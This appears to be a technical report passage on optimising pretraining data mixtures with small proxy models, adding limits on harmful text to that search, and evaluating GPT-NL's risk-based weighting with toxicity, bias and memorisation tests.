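Many mixtures can stay within a repetition cap. Under the rules described so far, a developer chooses among them by the size, quality or risk of each source, without testing how a model trained on the mixture performs. The developer can instead train small models, called proxy models, on different mixtures, measure how each one performs, and use the results to set the weights for the full-sized model.

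Almost all of these searches optimize for capability. A developer can add a limit on harm to the same calculation, but small models poorly predict some kinds of harm in larger ones.

### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, learned the weights with two models of 280 million parameters. They trained a reference model in the ordinary way on the Pile's default mixture. Then they trained a proxy model of the same size while an algorithm adjusted the weights of the 22 sources. At each step, the algorithm compared how badly the two models predicted each source:

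excess loss of a source = proxy model's loss − reference model's loss

The comparison matters because some text is hard for any model to predict. A list of random serial numbers always has a high loss, so an algorithm that set weights by loss alone would keep giving the list more weight. A high excess loss means that the proxy can still improve, because a model of the same size has already reached a lower loss on the same text.

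The algorithm multiplies each weight by *e* raised to the power of the source's excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two sources each have a weight of 0.5 and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, their new weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. This shifts the proxy's training toward the source with the highest excess loss, which reduces that loss. The weights change during training, and the final mixture is their average over all steps.

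Xie and colleagues used this mixture to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the default weights, and it reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computing power as training the large one.

By token count, the share of the Pile's web text (Pile-CC) rose from 11% to 61%, while that of PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. Even so, the large model predicted every source better, including those whose share had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text. If so, extra weight is most useful on text between these extremes, and what the model learns from it carries over to the rest.

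DoReMi's weights depend on the proxy model. With a one-billion-parameter proxy, most of the extra weight went to OpenWebText instead of Pile-CC. In Parmar and colleagues' 2024 comparison, DoReMi did slightly worse than weights chosen by hand. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, found that DoReMi's weights swing widely throughout training, so their average takes a long time to settle.

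DoReMi's aim also conflicts with weighting by risk. The algorithm gives more weight to any source that the proxy has not yet learned to predict, even if the developer would prefer the model to predict it badly. The shift to Pile-CC illustrates the danger, since Gao and colleagues found most of the Pile's other sources less profane. If 4.1% of Pile-CC were toxic, as Mendu and colleagues found for Common Crawl, and the text it displaced were clean, the share of toxic text in the mixture would rise by two percentage points. Based on the slopes from the 4chan experiment, that would raise a base model's toxicity scores by about 1.6 and 3 points out of 100.

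### Training many small models

Most later methods keep each proxy's mixture fixed and compare many proxies. They have three steps:

1. Train many proxy models on different mixtures and measure how well each one does.
2. Fit a function that predicts performance from the weights.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted performance and train the full-sized model on it.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*RegMix*, 2024) trained 512 small proxy models on different mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. They report that each proxy had a million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and trained on a billion tokens. Together, the proxies used about 2% of the computing power needed to train one billion-parameter model. The researchers chose the mixtures by randomly varying the sources' natural shares of the data, and included some extreme mixtures.

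They then used LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict each proxy's loss on Pile-CC from its mixture weights. The fitted function can score a million mixtures in under ten seconds. The top mixture might rank first only because of a prediction error, so they averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.

RegMix only needs to predict which mixtures will work better than others, not how good the large model will be. It assumes that mixtures keep the same order from best to worst as models grow and train for longer, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. To test this, they trained 64 models with a billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means that the orders are identical. When a linear function made the predictions, the correlation was 0.88. The mixture RegMix chose also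 did better than all 64 others.

Training 512 proxies on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 on 0.8 billion each, so adding proxies helped more than training each one for longer. Web text correlated more strongly with good results on other tasks than Wikipedia did, contrary to the usual view that Wikipedia is higher-quality data. But loss on Pile-CC is a questionable target for a developer worried about harm, because it rewards a model for predicting the abusive parts of web pages along with the rest.

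Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, replaced the decision trees with a formula:

loss on text of type *i* = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ × exp(*t*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *t*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + …)

Here *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the sampling weights, and *c*ᵢ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove. Each *t*ᵢⱼ describes how source *j* affects the prediction of text type *i*. A negative value means the source helps. In a test with three sources, the researchers fitted the formula to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others with an average error below 0.04.

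Ye and colleagues applied their formula to five broad groups of text and found that most groups had little effect on one another. Dialogue helped models predict web text, while code and mathematics made them worse at predicting prose. To extend the method to larger models, they used scaling laws to estimate how each mixture would perform with a larger model and more training, then fitted the formula to those estimates. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture they chose performed about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

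The formula has no term for combinations of sources. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) reanalysed the RegMix data with a term for every pair of sources. Several sources that looked weak alone were useful in combination, especially with web text. With 17 sources, however, the full function has 153 terms. Mao and Du also used statistical theory to choose the most informative mixtures instead of sampling them at random. In a simulation, this recovered the right order with about 25% fewer runs.

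### Olmix, the method behind Olmo 3

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the search that the Allen Institute for AI used while developing Olmo 3. Earlier methods differed on nearly every choice in the three steps, often with no stated reason, so the researchers tested the choices one at a time. Most of their tests divided a web corpus into 24 topics. To judge each chosen mixture, they trained a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measured, in bits per byte (lower is better), how well it predicted the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering.

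Proxies with a million parameters ranked mixtures less reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.73 with the billion-parameter models, compared with about 0.9 for proxies with 15 million parameters or more. Chen, Murray and colleagues chose proxies with 30 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. RegMix reported success with "1M" models, which seems to contradict these results, but when they examined its public code, they found that those models were closer to 15 million parameters. The studies also used different targets, one predicting web text and the other answering questions about mathematics. A developer should therefore avoid very small proxies.

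The number of proxies needed grew in proportion to the number of sources, in tests with 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics. Earlier work had assumed that it would grow with the square. The researchers recommend:

proxy runs ≥ 3 × (number of sources + 1)

Under this rule, 24 sources need 75 runs, and the 17 sources on which RegMix used 512 runs need 54. The rule assumes a log-linear function, adapted from Ye and colleagues' formula, in which the logarithm of the mixture-dependent part of the error is linear in the weights. With 75 runs or more, this function predicted results better than the alternatives. LightGBM needed more than 118 runs to fit well, which helps explain why studies with different numbers of proxies had recommended different functions.

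Fitting a separate function for each task also helped. The final models scored 0.765 bits per byte, compared with 0.774 when the researchers fitted one function to the average of all the tasks.

The function knows nothing about how much text exists. If it recommends 40% code and code is only 5% of the available text, a run long enough to use the whole corpus once would repeat the code eight times. Olmix therefore limits each weight:

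weight of source *j* ≤ *k* × (tokens in source *j*) / (total training tokens)

Here *k* is the repetition cap, which Chen, Murray and colleagues set to 4. The cap worked best when they applied it only to the final choice and let the proxies train on any mixture. Capping only the proxies still produced a recommendation with five repetitions, and capping both raised the final error from 0.765 to 0.786, probably because the proxies then covered too few mixtures. As the cap tightened, weight moved from the most useful topics, such as software development, to topics such as literature.

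The mixture with the best predicted score is risky to use directly because the predictions contain errors. Olmix adds a penalty for moving away from a starting mixture, called the prior:

quantity to minimise = average predicted error + 0.05 × sum of *w*ⱼ × ln(*w*ⱼ / prior weight of *j*)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the mixture equals the prior. Olmix's prior is proportional to size. In the tests, the search without a penalty found the mixture with the lowest predicted error, but the search with the penalty produced better models.

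Olmix can also reuse old weights when the sources change. Suppose a mixture has weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the developer adds a fourth source. The method treats the old three as a single source, keeps their relative shares, and searches only for the balance between that group and the new source. If the search gives the group 0.4 and the new source 0.6, the final weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

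Chen, Murray and colleagues tested reusing mixture weights on a corpus that changed five times and ended with 64 sources. Repeating the whole search after every change took 832 proxy runs and improved results by 12.2% over weights proportional to size. Reusing the old weights took 216 runs, 74% fewer, and improved results by 11.6%. Reuse worked less well when old and new sources affected the same tasks, as web pages about software and newly added code do. Recalculating the weight of the software pages as well raised the gain to 12.0%, with 272 runs in total.

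Risk ratings also change during a project. If a developer cleans or re-rates one archive, reuse reduces the search to two weights, one for that archive and one for everything else. This search takes nine proxy runs by the rule above.

### Faster searches

DeMix, a method that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decouple Searching from Training*, lets developers compare mixtures without training a new model for each one. The researchers trained seven copies of one base model, each on a different dataset combined with general text. To imitate a model trained on a particular mixture, they averaged the copies' parameters, using the mixture's shares as weights. They compared these merged models with 96 models trained on different mixtures. The merged models ranked the mixtures with a correlation of 0.81 and used 211 billion training tokens, while ordinary proxies needed 1,344 billion to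 reach 0.82.

Among the best quarter of mixtures, the merged models ranked mathematics results almost perfectly but did no better than chance on general language tests, a weakness not visible in the averages. A developer could rely on the merged models to avoid bad mixtures, but less so to choose between good ones.

*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one proxy model. The proxy trains on every source equally often, and the algorithm multiplies each source's loss by an adjustable weight. At intervals, the algorithm checks whether learning from a source moves the proxy's parameters in a direction that also improves its predictions on a separate test set. If so, it increases that source's weight. At the end, the loss weights become the sampling weights for the large model. The search took 1.3 GPU-hours and was up to 550 times faster than RegMix.

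FastMix treats loss weights and sampling weights as mathematically equivalent. The two give the same average loss for a given model, but they can lead to different training results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained models on seven tokens of general knowledge for each token of mathematics. When they doubled the loss weight for mathematics without changing the sampling, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 38.6% on school mathematics problems and from 31.4% to 32.3% on general knowledge. Sampling a source more often gives the model more examples and so a more reliable estimate of what to learn, whereas a larger loss weight makes it learn more strongly from the examples it already has.

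A developer could also down-weight a risky source by keeping its sampling weight and halving its loss weight, so that no other source has to be repeated more often to fill the token target. The model would still train on every slur and phone number just as often, but its parameters would change less each time. Zhang, Wei and colleagues used such loss weights during instruction tuning, but no known experiment has tested them on harmful text in pretraining.

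Weights can also change during the main training run. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that several existing methods assume a relationship between weights and loss but estimate it inaccurately. Aioli measures this relationship repeatedly during training and adjusts the weights to match. Li, Zhang and colleagues adjust loss weights instead, giving more weight to sources the model already predicts well.

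A risk limit is harder to enforce when weights change during training. A source might have a low average weight but supply most of its tokens near the end, when Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that models memorise more. The developer would need to limit both the running total of tokens from each risky source and the source's weight in the last part of training. A rule that favours predictable text could also give more weight to official documents full of stock phrases, which lose their value after fewer repetitions than other text.

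Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the three-step method on a larger scale. Poolside used its AutoMixer to choose the mixture for one of its coding models, Laguna XS.2. For each search, the team trained about 60 proxies with half a billion parameters on about 60 billion tokens each, using more than 50 groups of data. They limited how far the search could move from a hand-designed starting mixture, and fitted separate functions for coding, mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge.

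In a smaller test, the new mixture improved a model's scores by 43% on one coding benchmark and 41% on school mathematics. The model also improved on coding tests that the search had not used. But its scores fell by 0.9% to 6.8% on four tests that mainly measure common sense. Poolside accepted these losses because it had aimed the search at coding. The losses show how a search can weaken an ability that has little influence on its target, and safety could suffer in the same way.

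### What transfers poorly

A search is useful only if its result still holds for the final model. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that results often transfer poorly to different sources, model designs, goals or test sets. DoReMi and similar methods are the most affected because they take the weights directly from one proxy model. If the developer adds a source or changes the training settings, they have to start the search again. A fitted function is easier to reuse, but it leaves out much of what determines the best mixture.

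Scale is one factor that tuning with small models may miss. The survey notes that code and mathematics can speed up learning in a short run but add less in a long one, when varied web text may become more useful. Yuan and colleagues found that the relative rankings of sources could reverse with ten times as much data, which violates rank invariance, the assumption that rankings hold across scales. Curves fitted to small runs also predicted the wrong trend for two sources.

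Newer formulas therefore include other variables besides the weights. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) adds model size and the number of training tokens, and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) models the joint effect of mixture and model size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its formula found better mixtures than Ye and colleagues' formula and RegMix in all four settings tested. These improvements are in how well models predict text. None of the papers shows that mixtures ranked by harm stay in the same order as models grow.

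### Whether any search counts harm

None of the pretraining searches above includes toxicity, bias, privacy or misuse in its target.

| Search | Small models trained | What the search tries to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 2 with 280 million parameters | Prediction of the source with the largest excess loss |
| RegMix | 512 with 1 million | Prediction of web text |
| Data Mixing Laws | Several sizes from 70 million | Prediction of a chosen test set |
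| Olmix | 75 with 30 million, for 24 sources | Mathematics, code and question answering |
| DeMix | 7 with 1.7 billion, then merged | General language, code and mathematics |
| FastMix | 1 with about 1 million | Prediction of web text |
| AutoMixer | About 60 with 500 million | Coding, mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge |

Harm sometimes affects the weights indirectly. Poolside's scale for rating web pages gives a low score to text with "toxic patterns, or misinformation", and its sampling favours pages with higher scores. However, the scale measures whether a page is useful for training, and Poolside does not list toxicity among the properties for its automatic scores. Chen, Murray and colleagues suggest that the best mixtures of web topics leave out some uninformative ones, such as adult content. A search for weights that improve capability might therefore remove some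 risky text, but only if that text is also of little use.

*AutoMixAlign* (2025) covers harmlessness, but it mixes data for preference tuning, a form of post-training. Researchers combined a helpfulness dataset with a harmlessness dataset, then tested the models on Toxigen, scored so that higher is better. The starting model scored 51.6%. Training only on the helpfulness data lowered this to 36.1%, while every mixture that included the harmlessness data raised it above 99%. The main advantage of the adaptive mixtures was that they preserved more of the model's helpfulness. Preference data directly train the model to avoid certain answers, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of reweighting newspapers and web pages in pretraining.

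The choice of harm measure can also change which corpus looks safest. *MixtureVitae* (2025) compares models trained in the same way for 300 billion tokens on different corpora. The table gives the percentage of harmful results on three tests. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench consist of requests that a model should refuse.

| Test | MixtureVitae | Comma | Common Corpus, English | Nemotron-HQ-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
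| Toxigen | 8.1% | 9.0% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 28.2% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| AdvBench | 86.9% | 92.1% | 70.6% | 85.8% |

MixtureVitae gives the best result on Toxigen and the worst on Do-Not-Answer, probably because it includes a lot of instruction data, which makes a model better at following both harmful and harmless requests. The English part of Common Corpus is the worst on Toxigen but clearly the best on AdvBench. A search to minimise successful attacks on base models might therefore select a mixture that makes the model worse at following instructions in general. Measures of toxic text are a safer choice for tuning pretraining mixtures, and refusals can be tested after post-training.

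### Putting a limit on harmful text

The simplest way to include harm is to set a maximum harmful-text rate for the mixture. The search then minimises the same predicted error as before, subject to one more condition:

sum over all sources of (sampling weight × harmful-text rate) ≤ limit

The developer needs no additional proxies, because the risk rating already gives the rates. The developer can also set separate limits for sexual content, hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, so that a reduction in one does not hide an increase in another. For personal data, lowering the cap on how often the source is repeated is more useful than limiting its share of the mixture.

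In the earlier example, the government documents, magazines and forum hold 15, 5 and 5 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% are harmful, and the target is 75 billion. With a cap of four repetitions, the developer finds the least harmful mixture by using as much of the safest source as the cap allows, then moving on to the next safest:

government documents: 4 × 15 = 60 billion tokens, of which 0.060 billion are harmful

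magazines: 75 − 60 = 15 billion tokens, of which 0.075 billion are harmful

lowest possible harmful share = (0.060 + 0.075) / 75 = 0.18%

The lowest possible harmful share is 0.18%, because replacing any of the government text with magazines or forum posts would raise it, as would replacing magazines with forum posts. Using as much of the riskiest text as possible gives the highest share, 1.25%. A limit below 0.18% would therefore be impossible to meet, and a limit above 1.25% would have no effect.

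Between these values, the limit determines how much forum text the search can use. The table shows the most forum text it could choose with the government documents repeated four times.

| Limit on harmful text | Largest forum weight | Passes through the forum | Passes through the magazines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.25% | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.50% | 0.09 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.75% | 0.16 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

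If the developer needs 0.15%, something other than the weights has to change. The developer could raise the cap to about 4.4, shorten the run to about 69 billion tokens, or leave both unchanged and remove 30% of the harmful text from the magazines. Removing the text is the best option if a classifier can find that much without deleting much else, because it avoids both additional repetition and a shorter run.

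The limit is only as reliable as the estimated rates of harmful text, and a search tends to favour sources whose rates are underestimated. If the true rate for the magazines were 1.5% instead of 0.5%, the mixture with an estimated harmful share of 0.18% would actually contain 0.38%. A cautious developer would use the upper end of each estimate's margin of error, especially for sources with few checked samples.

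The penalty in Olmix can also conflict with the limit. The natural shares of the three sources are 60%, 20% and 20%. Moving from these to the least harmful mixture would add about 0.012 to the quantity that the search minimises, more than the 0.009 that the researchers gained by fitting a separate function for each task. The developer can avoid this by using risk-adjusted weights as the prior. The multipliers in the earlier example gave shares of 80%, 13% and 7%. With those shares as the prior, the search would move far towards the forum only if doing so clearly improved capability.

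### Fitting a function for harm

A limit on harmful text assumes that every harmful token has the same effect and that harmless sources differ only in how much harmful text they displace. The developer can drop these assumptions by measuring harm in the proxies themselves. Each proxy takes a toxicity or bias test as well as the capability tests, and the developer fits another function to the results:

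predicted toxicity = *c* + *k* × exp(*t*₁*w*₁ + *t*₂*w*₂ + …)

The search can then reject any mixture whose predicted toxicity is above a chosen level. A function like this could pick up effects that harmful-text rates miss, such as the rise in toxic generation when Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia. If that rise was real, Wikipedia would have a negative *t*, and keeping it would help a mixture stay below the chosen level, regardless of its effect on capability.

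The differences between ordinary mixtures are small and noisy, so a developer can train the proxies on more extreme ones. If some proxies train on 50% forum text and others on none, the forum's effect should be much easier to see. The developer can then use the fitted function to estimate the effect of smaller changes, although it may be less accurate near the low shares that matter most.

The shape of the function also matters, because the log-linear formula can only rise or only fall along any straight path from one mixture to another. It could fit the results for the base models in the 4chan experiment, but not for the same models after preference training, whose toxicity fell and then rose as the share of 4chan text grew. Minimizing a log-linear function fitted to those later results would lead to using as much 4chan text as the other limits allowed. A quadratic function, such as the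 one Mao and Du use for pairs of sources, puts the lowest Toxigen score at a 4chan share of about 14%.

The developer must therefore also decide whether to test the proxies before or after post-training. Testing them after post-training would be closer to real use, but models with 30 million parameters cannot hold a useful conversation or give a meaningful refusal. Chen, Miao and colleagues suggest that a mixture with too much narrow or biased text may make later safety training harder. The 4chan experiment found the opposite for moderate shares of one source, so neither result is a sound general rule to build into a search.

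### Harms that small models may not show

A proxy model can show a harm only if it is large enough to learn it. In the experiment with invented biographies, larger models learned much rarer facts. If the measured trend held over the whole range, a model of GPT-NL's size could learn facts roughly 2,400 times rarer than those a 30-million-parameter proxy could learn. A search based on such proxies would rate a source of hazardous technical knowledge as harmless because none of them had learned anything from it.

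Small models can also lead a developer to overestimate the benefit of giving a source less weight. In Graf and colleagues' experiment with slanted claims, cutting the slanted share a hundredfold removed 84% of the effect in the smallest base model but only 41% in the largest.

Part of the difference comes from the amount of training. A proxy run gives each source the same share of the mixture but uses far fewer tokens. Suppose a collection of 1.7 billion tokens, the size of GPT-NL's Dutch archives, has a weight of 1%. A main run of 1.6 trillion tokens repeats the collection about nine times. A proxy run of 3 billion tokens covers less than 2% of it once, so the proxy cannot memorise a phone number through repetition. If 1,000 planted documents were spread evenly through the full run, the proxy run would include about two.

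The developer can correct the number of repetitions by shrinking every source in proportion to the proxy's training run. The collection above would become a sample of about 3 million tokens, which the proxy would also train on nine times. This makes the loss of value from repeated text easier to detect. It does not solve the problem for memorisation, because larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a passage. Nor does it solve the problem for planted behaviours, which depend on the number of documents.

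Some harms appear in small models if the test compares probabilities instead of judging the text the model writes. Trhlik and colleagues tested very small models this way on stereotyped sentences, and researchers could test proxy models for toxic language with the same method. But these bias and toxicity tests may rank mixtures differently on small models than on large ones, and no known study has measured the rank correlation for harm as Olmix did for capability.

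Larger proxies would make such a study possible. Li, Chen and colleagues found clear differences in toxicity between models with about a billion parameters trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token, training five such models would take about 0.2% of the computation of GPT-NL's main training. A developer could use small proxies to find a few promising mixtures, then train a billion-parameter model on each and choose the mixture that gives the least harmful output. DeMix might require even less computation, because a copy of the model trained on the risky source could be merged with the others in any proportion, but its researchers have not tested whether merged models are as toxic as models trained on the real mixture.

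## Checking and documenting the result

To find out whether weighting by risk made the final model less harmful, the developer has to compare it with a model trained without the risk-based weights. A low toxicity score for the final model is not enough, because the filters or the post-training could be the reason. Tests on small models can help the developer choose a mixture, but they cannot establish that the weighting made the final model less harmful.

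### Two models that differ only in their weights

The two models need the same architecture, tokenizer, filters, token budget and post-training. Each language must make up the same share of the training text in both, or the comparison would partly measure the effect of more or less Dutch. For GPT-NL's archives, the earlier calculation gives suitable mixtures for the first epoch: one model is trained on all Dutch text 6.75 times, and the other on the archives 3.5 times and the rest of the Dutch text 7 times.

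Two more models would make the result easier to interpret. The developer trains the first without the archives, which shows roughly the largest effect that down-weighting them could have. If that model is no less harmful, smaller cuts are hardly worth testing. For the second, the developer cuts a low-risk source of similar size by the same number of tokens. If this model improves just as much, the risk ratings did not cause the improvement.

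Few projects can afford to train several full-sized models, so most of this work has to use models of about a billion parameters. GPT-NL's training schedule allows a full-size test with less compute. The learning rate stayed constant through the main epochs and fell only during annealing, so the team can start more than one annealing run from the same saved model. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues describe annealing a copy of the model after the second epoch while the third went ahead. Two annealing runs, one with risk-based weights and one without, would each take about 108 billion tokens, or 7% of the main training. This would test the weights only at the end of training, but that is also when models memorise most.

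Developers should train both models with the same code. When the GPT-NL team fine-tuned the open model Olmo 2 on the same data Olmo 2's developers had used, the scores differed noticeably from what the team expected, and they could not say why. If a developer used someone else's published model for comparison, a gap like that could easily hide the effect of the weights.

Each model should be tested both before and after post-training, because post-training can reverse how two base models rank. The tests should also cover every main language. If the risky sources are in Dutch, for example, their effect may show up only in Dutch tests.

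### Toxicity scores in Dutch

Both models should get the same prompts in the toxicity test. Some should be ordinary requests and others provocative, since a mixture may affect only the answers to provocative ones.

A toxicity classifier that works in English may not work in Dutch. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective API gave German text much higher toxicity scores than English translations of the same text. On average, a moderator who relied on the scores would have acted on four times as many tweets in German as in English. No comparable test for Dutch is known. A developer should therefore compare the two models within each language rather than infer from raw scores that a model is more toxic in Dutch than in English.

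Translated prompts are another source of error. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) note in *From Values to Benchmarks* that most multilingual benchmarks are translated from English and that translation introduces mistakes. They prefer tests written in Dutch or translated by people.

The developer should score the outputs with a different classifier from the one that rated the sources. If the same classifier does both and fails to detect old-fashioned insults, it will give an archive full of them a low risk level and then miss the same insults in the model's answers, so the safeguard would appear to work whatever the model had learned. Dutch readers should also label a sample of outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include outputs that the classifier passed.

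### Other harms and lost abilities

*Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) tests for bias using 1,463 pairs of Dutch sentences in nine categories, adapted from an English test. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, so 50% is neutral. With 1,463 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. For a category with a ninth of the pairs, it is nearly 8 points, so the test could miss, for example, a moderate change in bias towards disabled people. Strazda and Spanakis also found that giving a model a persona changed its score, so both models in a comparison need identical prompts.

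Averages can hide strong biases that point in opposite directions. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) applies a similar test to stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. The weighted average across all the models tested was 50.3, which looks neutral, but the average was 79 for stereotypes about nonbinary people and 36 for those about gay people. Scores also depend on which stereotypes are tested. GPT2 Dutch large scored 55 for asexual people on one set of sentences and 93 on a set built only from newly added Dutch stereotypes.

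For personal data, the developer can run the recall tests described earlier on passages from the training text, and again on passages the model never trained on to measure how often it produces the right answer by chance. The GPT-NL team already has suitable passages, because it set aside 2% of the text in almost every dataset. It could compare recall of trained and untrained text for each dataset, then check whether the gap is larger for datasets that were repeated more often in training. This needs no second model, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the datasets also differ in style and age. The team would first have to remove documents that appear in two datasets, since the model may have trained on another copy of the text that was set aside.

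Tests of dangerous knowledge are usually multiple-choice, which can make a model look safer than it is. A base model may know a fact but fail to answer with the letter A, B, C or D. GPT-NL's base model scores close to guessing on Dutch multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, so a similar test on weapons would be a poor measure of its hazardous knowledge. A better test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers, and includes harmless questions of similar difficulty to check that the method can detect knowledge.

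The developer also has to measure what the model lost. General benchmarks are unlikely to show the effect of a cut to one archive. It would be more useful to test whether the model knows about events that the archive records, whether it still understands dialect and slang, and how well it recognises abusive language. The last ability matters to the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which, according to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), is fine-tuning GPT-NL to classify evidence from criminal cases.

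Running this many tests raises the chance of a false positive. Five measures in two languages, each taken before and after post-training, make 20 comparisons. If the weights had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one difference looked significant at the usual 5% level. The developer should name one main measure before training starts and treat the others as supporting evidence.

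### How many outputs and how many models

Suppose one model gives harmful answers 3% of the time and the other 2%. The number of outputs needed to tell them apart is:

outputs per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harmful-output rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). With rates of 0.03 and 0.02, the result is 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 outputs per model.

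| Harmful-output rates | Scorer | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | Perfect | 290 |
| 3% and 2% | Perfect | 3,800 |
| 3% and 2% | Finds 51% of harmful outputs, flags 1% of harmless ones | 13,800 |
| 3% and 2.5% | Perfect | 16,800 |
| 3% and 2.9% | Perfect | 450,000 |

The third row assumes that the scorer finds the same share of toxic text as Perspective API did in Mendu and colleagues' test. The measured rates would then be 2.5% and 2.0%, so the scorer's errors halve the measured difference and more than triple the number of outputs needed. Provocative prompts raise both rates, so the test needs far fewer outputs, but the result then applies only to those prompts.

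The last row is the most relevant to GPT-NL's archives, where the expected effect of four repetitions instead of seven is very small. A test with 3,800 outputs would almost certainly find no significant difference. The weights could still have had an effect, so the developer should publish the margin of error with the result.

The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, but continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If the developer takes 25 continuations from each prompt and their correlation is 0.1, the number of outputs needed rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, to about 13,000 outputs from some 520 prompts. Using more prompts with fewer continuations of each is more efficient.

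More outputs cannot correct for differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds will not be equally toxic. The number of models needed for each mixture is approximately:

runs per mixture = 2 × 7.85 × (variance between runs + variance from sampling outputs) / (difference)²

If the harmful-output rate typically varies by half a percentage point between runs, two models trained on identical mixtures will differ by a full point or more about one time in six. Detecting a one-point difference between mixtures would then take about five runs of each with 3,800 outputs per model, or four runs of each with unlimited outputs. The half-point figure is an assumption, which a developer can replace with an estimate from several small models trained on the same mixture. If a developer trains only one full-sized model per mixture, the outputs alone can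 show that the two models differ, but not that the weights caused the difference.

### What is known about the finished GPT-NL model

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues tested GPT-NL's base model with EuroEval, a collection of benchmarks for European languages that runs each test ten times on resampled data. The table gives the scores, which can't be compared between rows because they are on different scales. On the last three tasks, random guessing would score about zero.

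| Task | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 58 | 90 |
| Summarising | 67 | 61 |
| Reading comprehension | 66 | 51 |
| Finding names in text | 38 | 36 |
| Spotting ungrammatical sentences | 17 | 19 |
| General knowledge | 10 | 2 |
| Common sense | 3 | −2 |

They say the model has trouble with tasks that require a single-letter answer, which may explain part of the last three results. In a separate test of finding and using information in long texts, an intermediate version of GPT-NL averaged 0.80 at about 4,000 tokens and 0.70 at 16,000. Llama 3.1 scored 0.95 and 0.92.

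Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) compares GPT-NL's Dutch scores with those of other models. It draws on an analysis by Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the Netherlands Forensic Institute's work on GPT-NL until September 2025. He compared four of the scores (knowledge, summarising, reading comprehension and grammar) with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. On each task, at least two of the three models beat GPT-NL. Open Future added Apertus-8B, a smaller Swiss model trained partly on web text, which beat GPT-NL on all four tasks and scored 41 on knowledge.

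The makers of GPT-NL have been more positive about its summaries. In TNO's progress report, Lensink says the model already summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", and slides by GPT-NL (2026) list OLMo2 as a model it beats. But Open Future points out that the measure used for summaries has a practical floor of about 61, which is GPT-NL's Dutch score. The makers' claims may refer to a different version or test. Fine-tuning could also improve the scores, although Rijgersberg expects modest gains.

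Open Future attributes GPT-NL's weak results to the decision not to use the open web, but acknowledges that the comparison with Apertus is not a controlled experiment. Apertus's corpus is also larger and composed differently. Heavy repetition of Dutch text could also have caused the weak results, and these scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

Much less information is available about harm. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that Dutch bias benchmarks were still in development, and they left red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) to a separate team. GPT-NL has no known public results for toxicity, bias or red-teaming. The project's internal tests include harmlessness, which another language model rates from 1 to 5, but the team's discussion of the results covers tasks such as summarising and reasoning. The tests use the same sources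 as the fine-tuning data, and versions of the model that did well on them often did worse on EuroEval, so a good harmlessness score might not carry over to unfamiliar prompts either.

Outside tests have not filled the gap. Samson and colleagues evaluated more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam and say GPT-NL has had limited evaluation. Their tests cover bias by age, origin, disability and gender, but the city's advisers gave the handling of harmful language a lower priority. The city also warns that its bias tests use only a few scenarios. The pilots mainly test usefulness. For example, the developers of Gem, a chatbot used by about 30 municipalities, are checking how well GPT-NL answers residents' questions.

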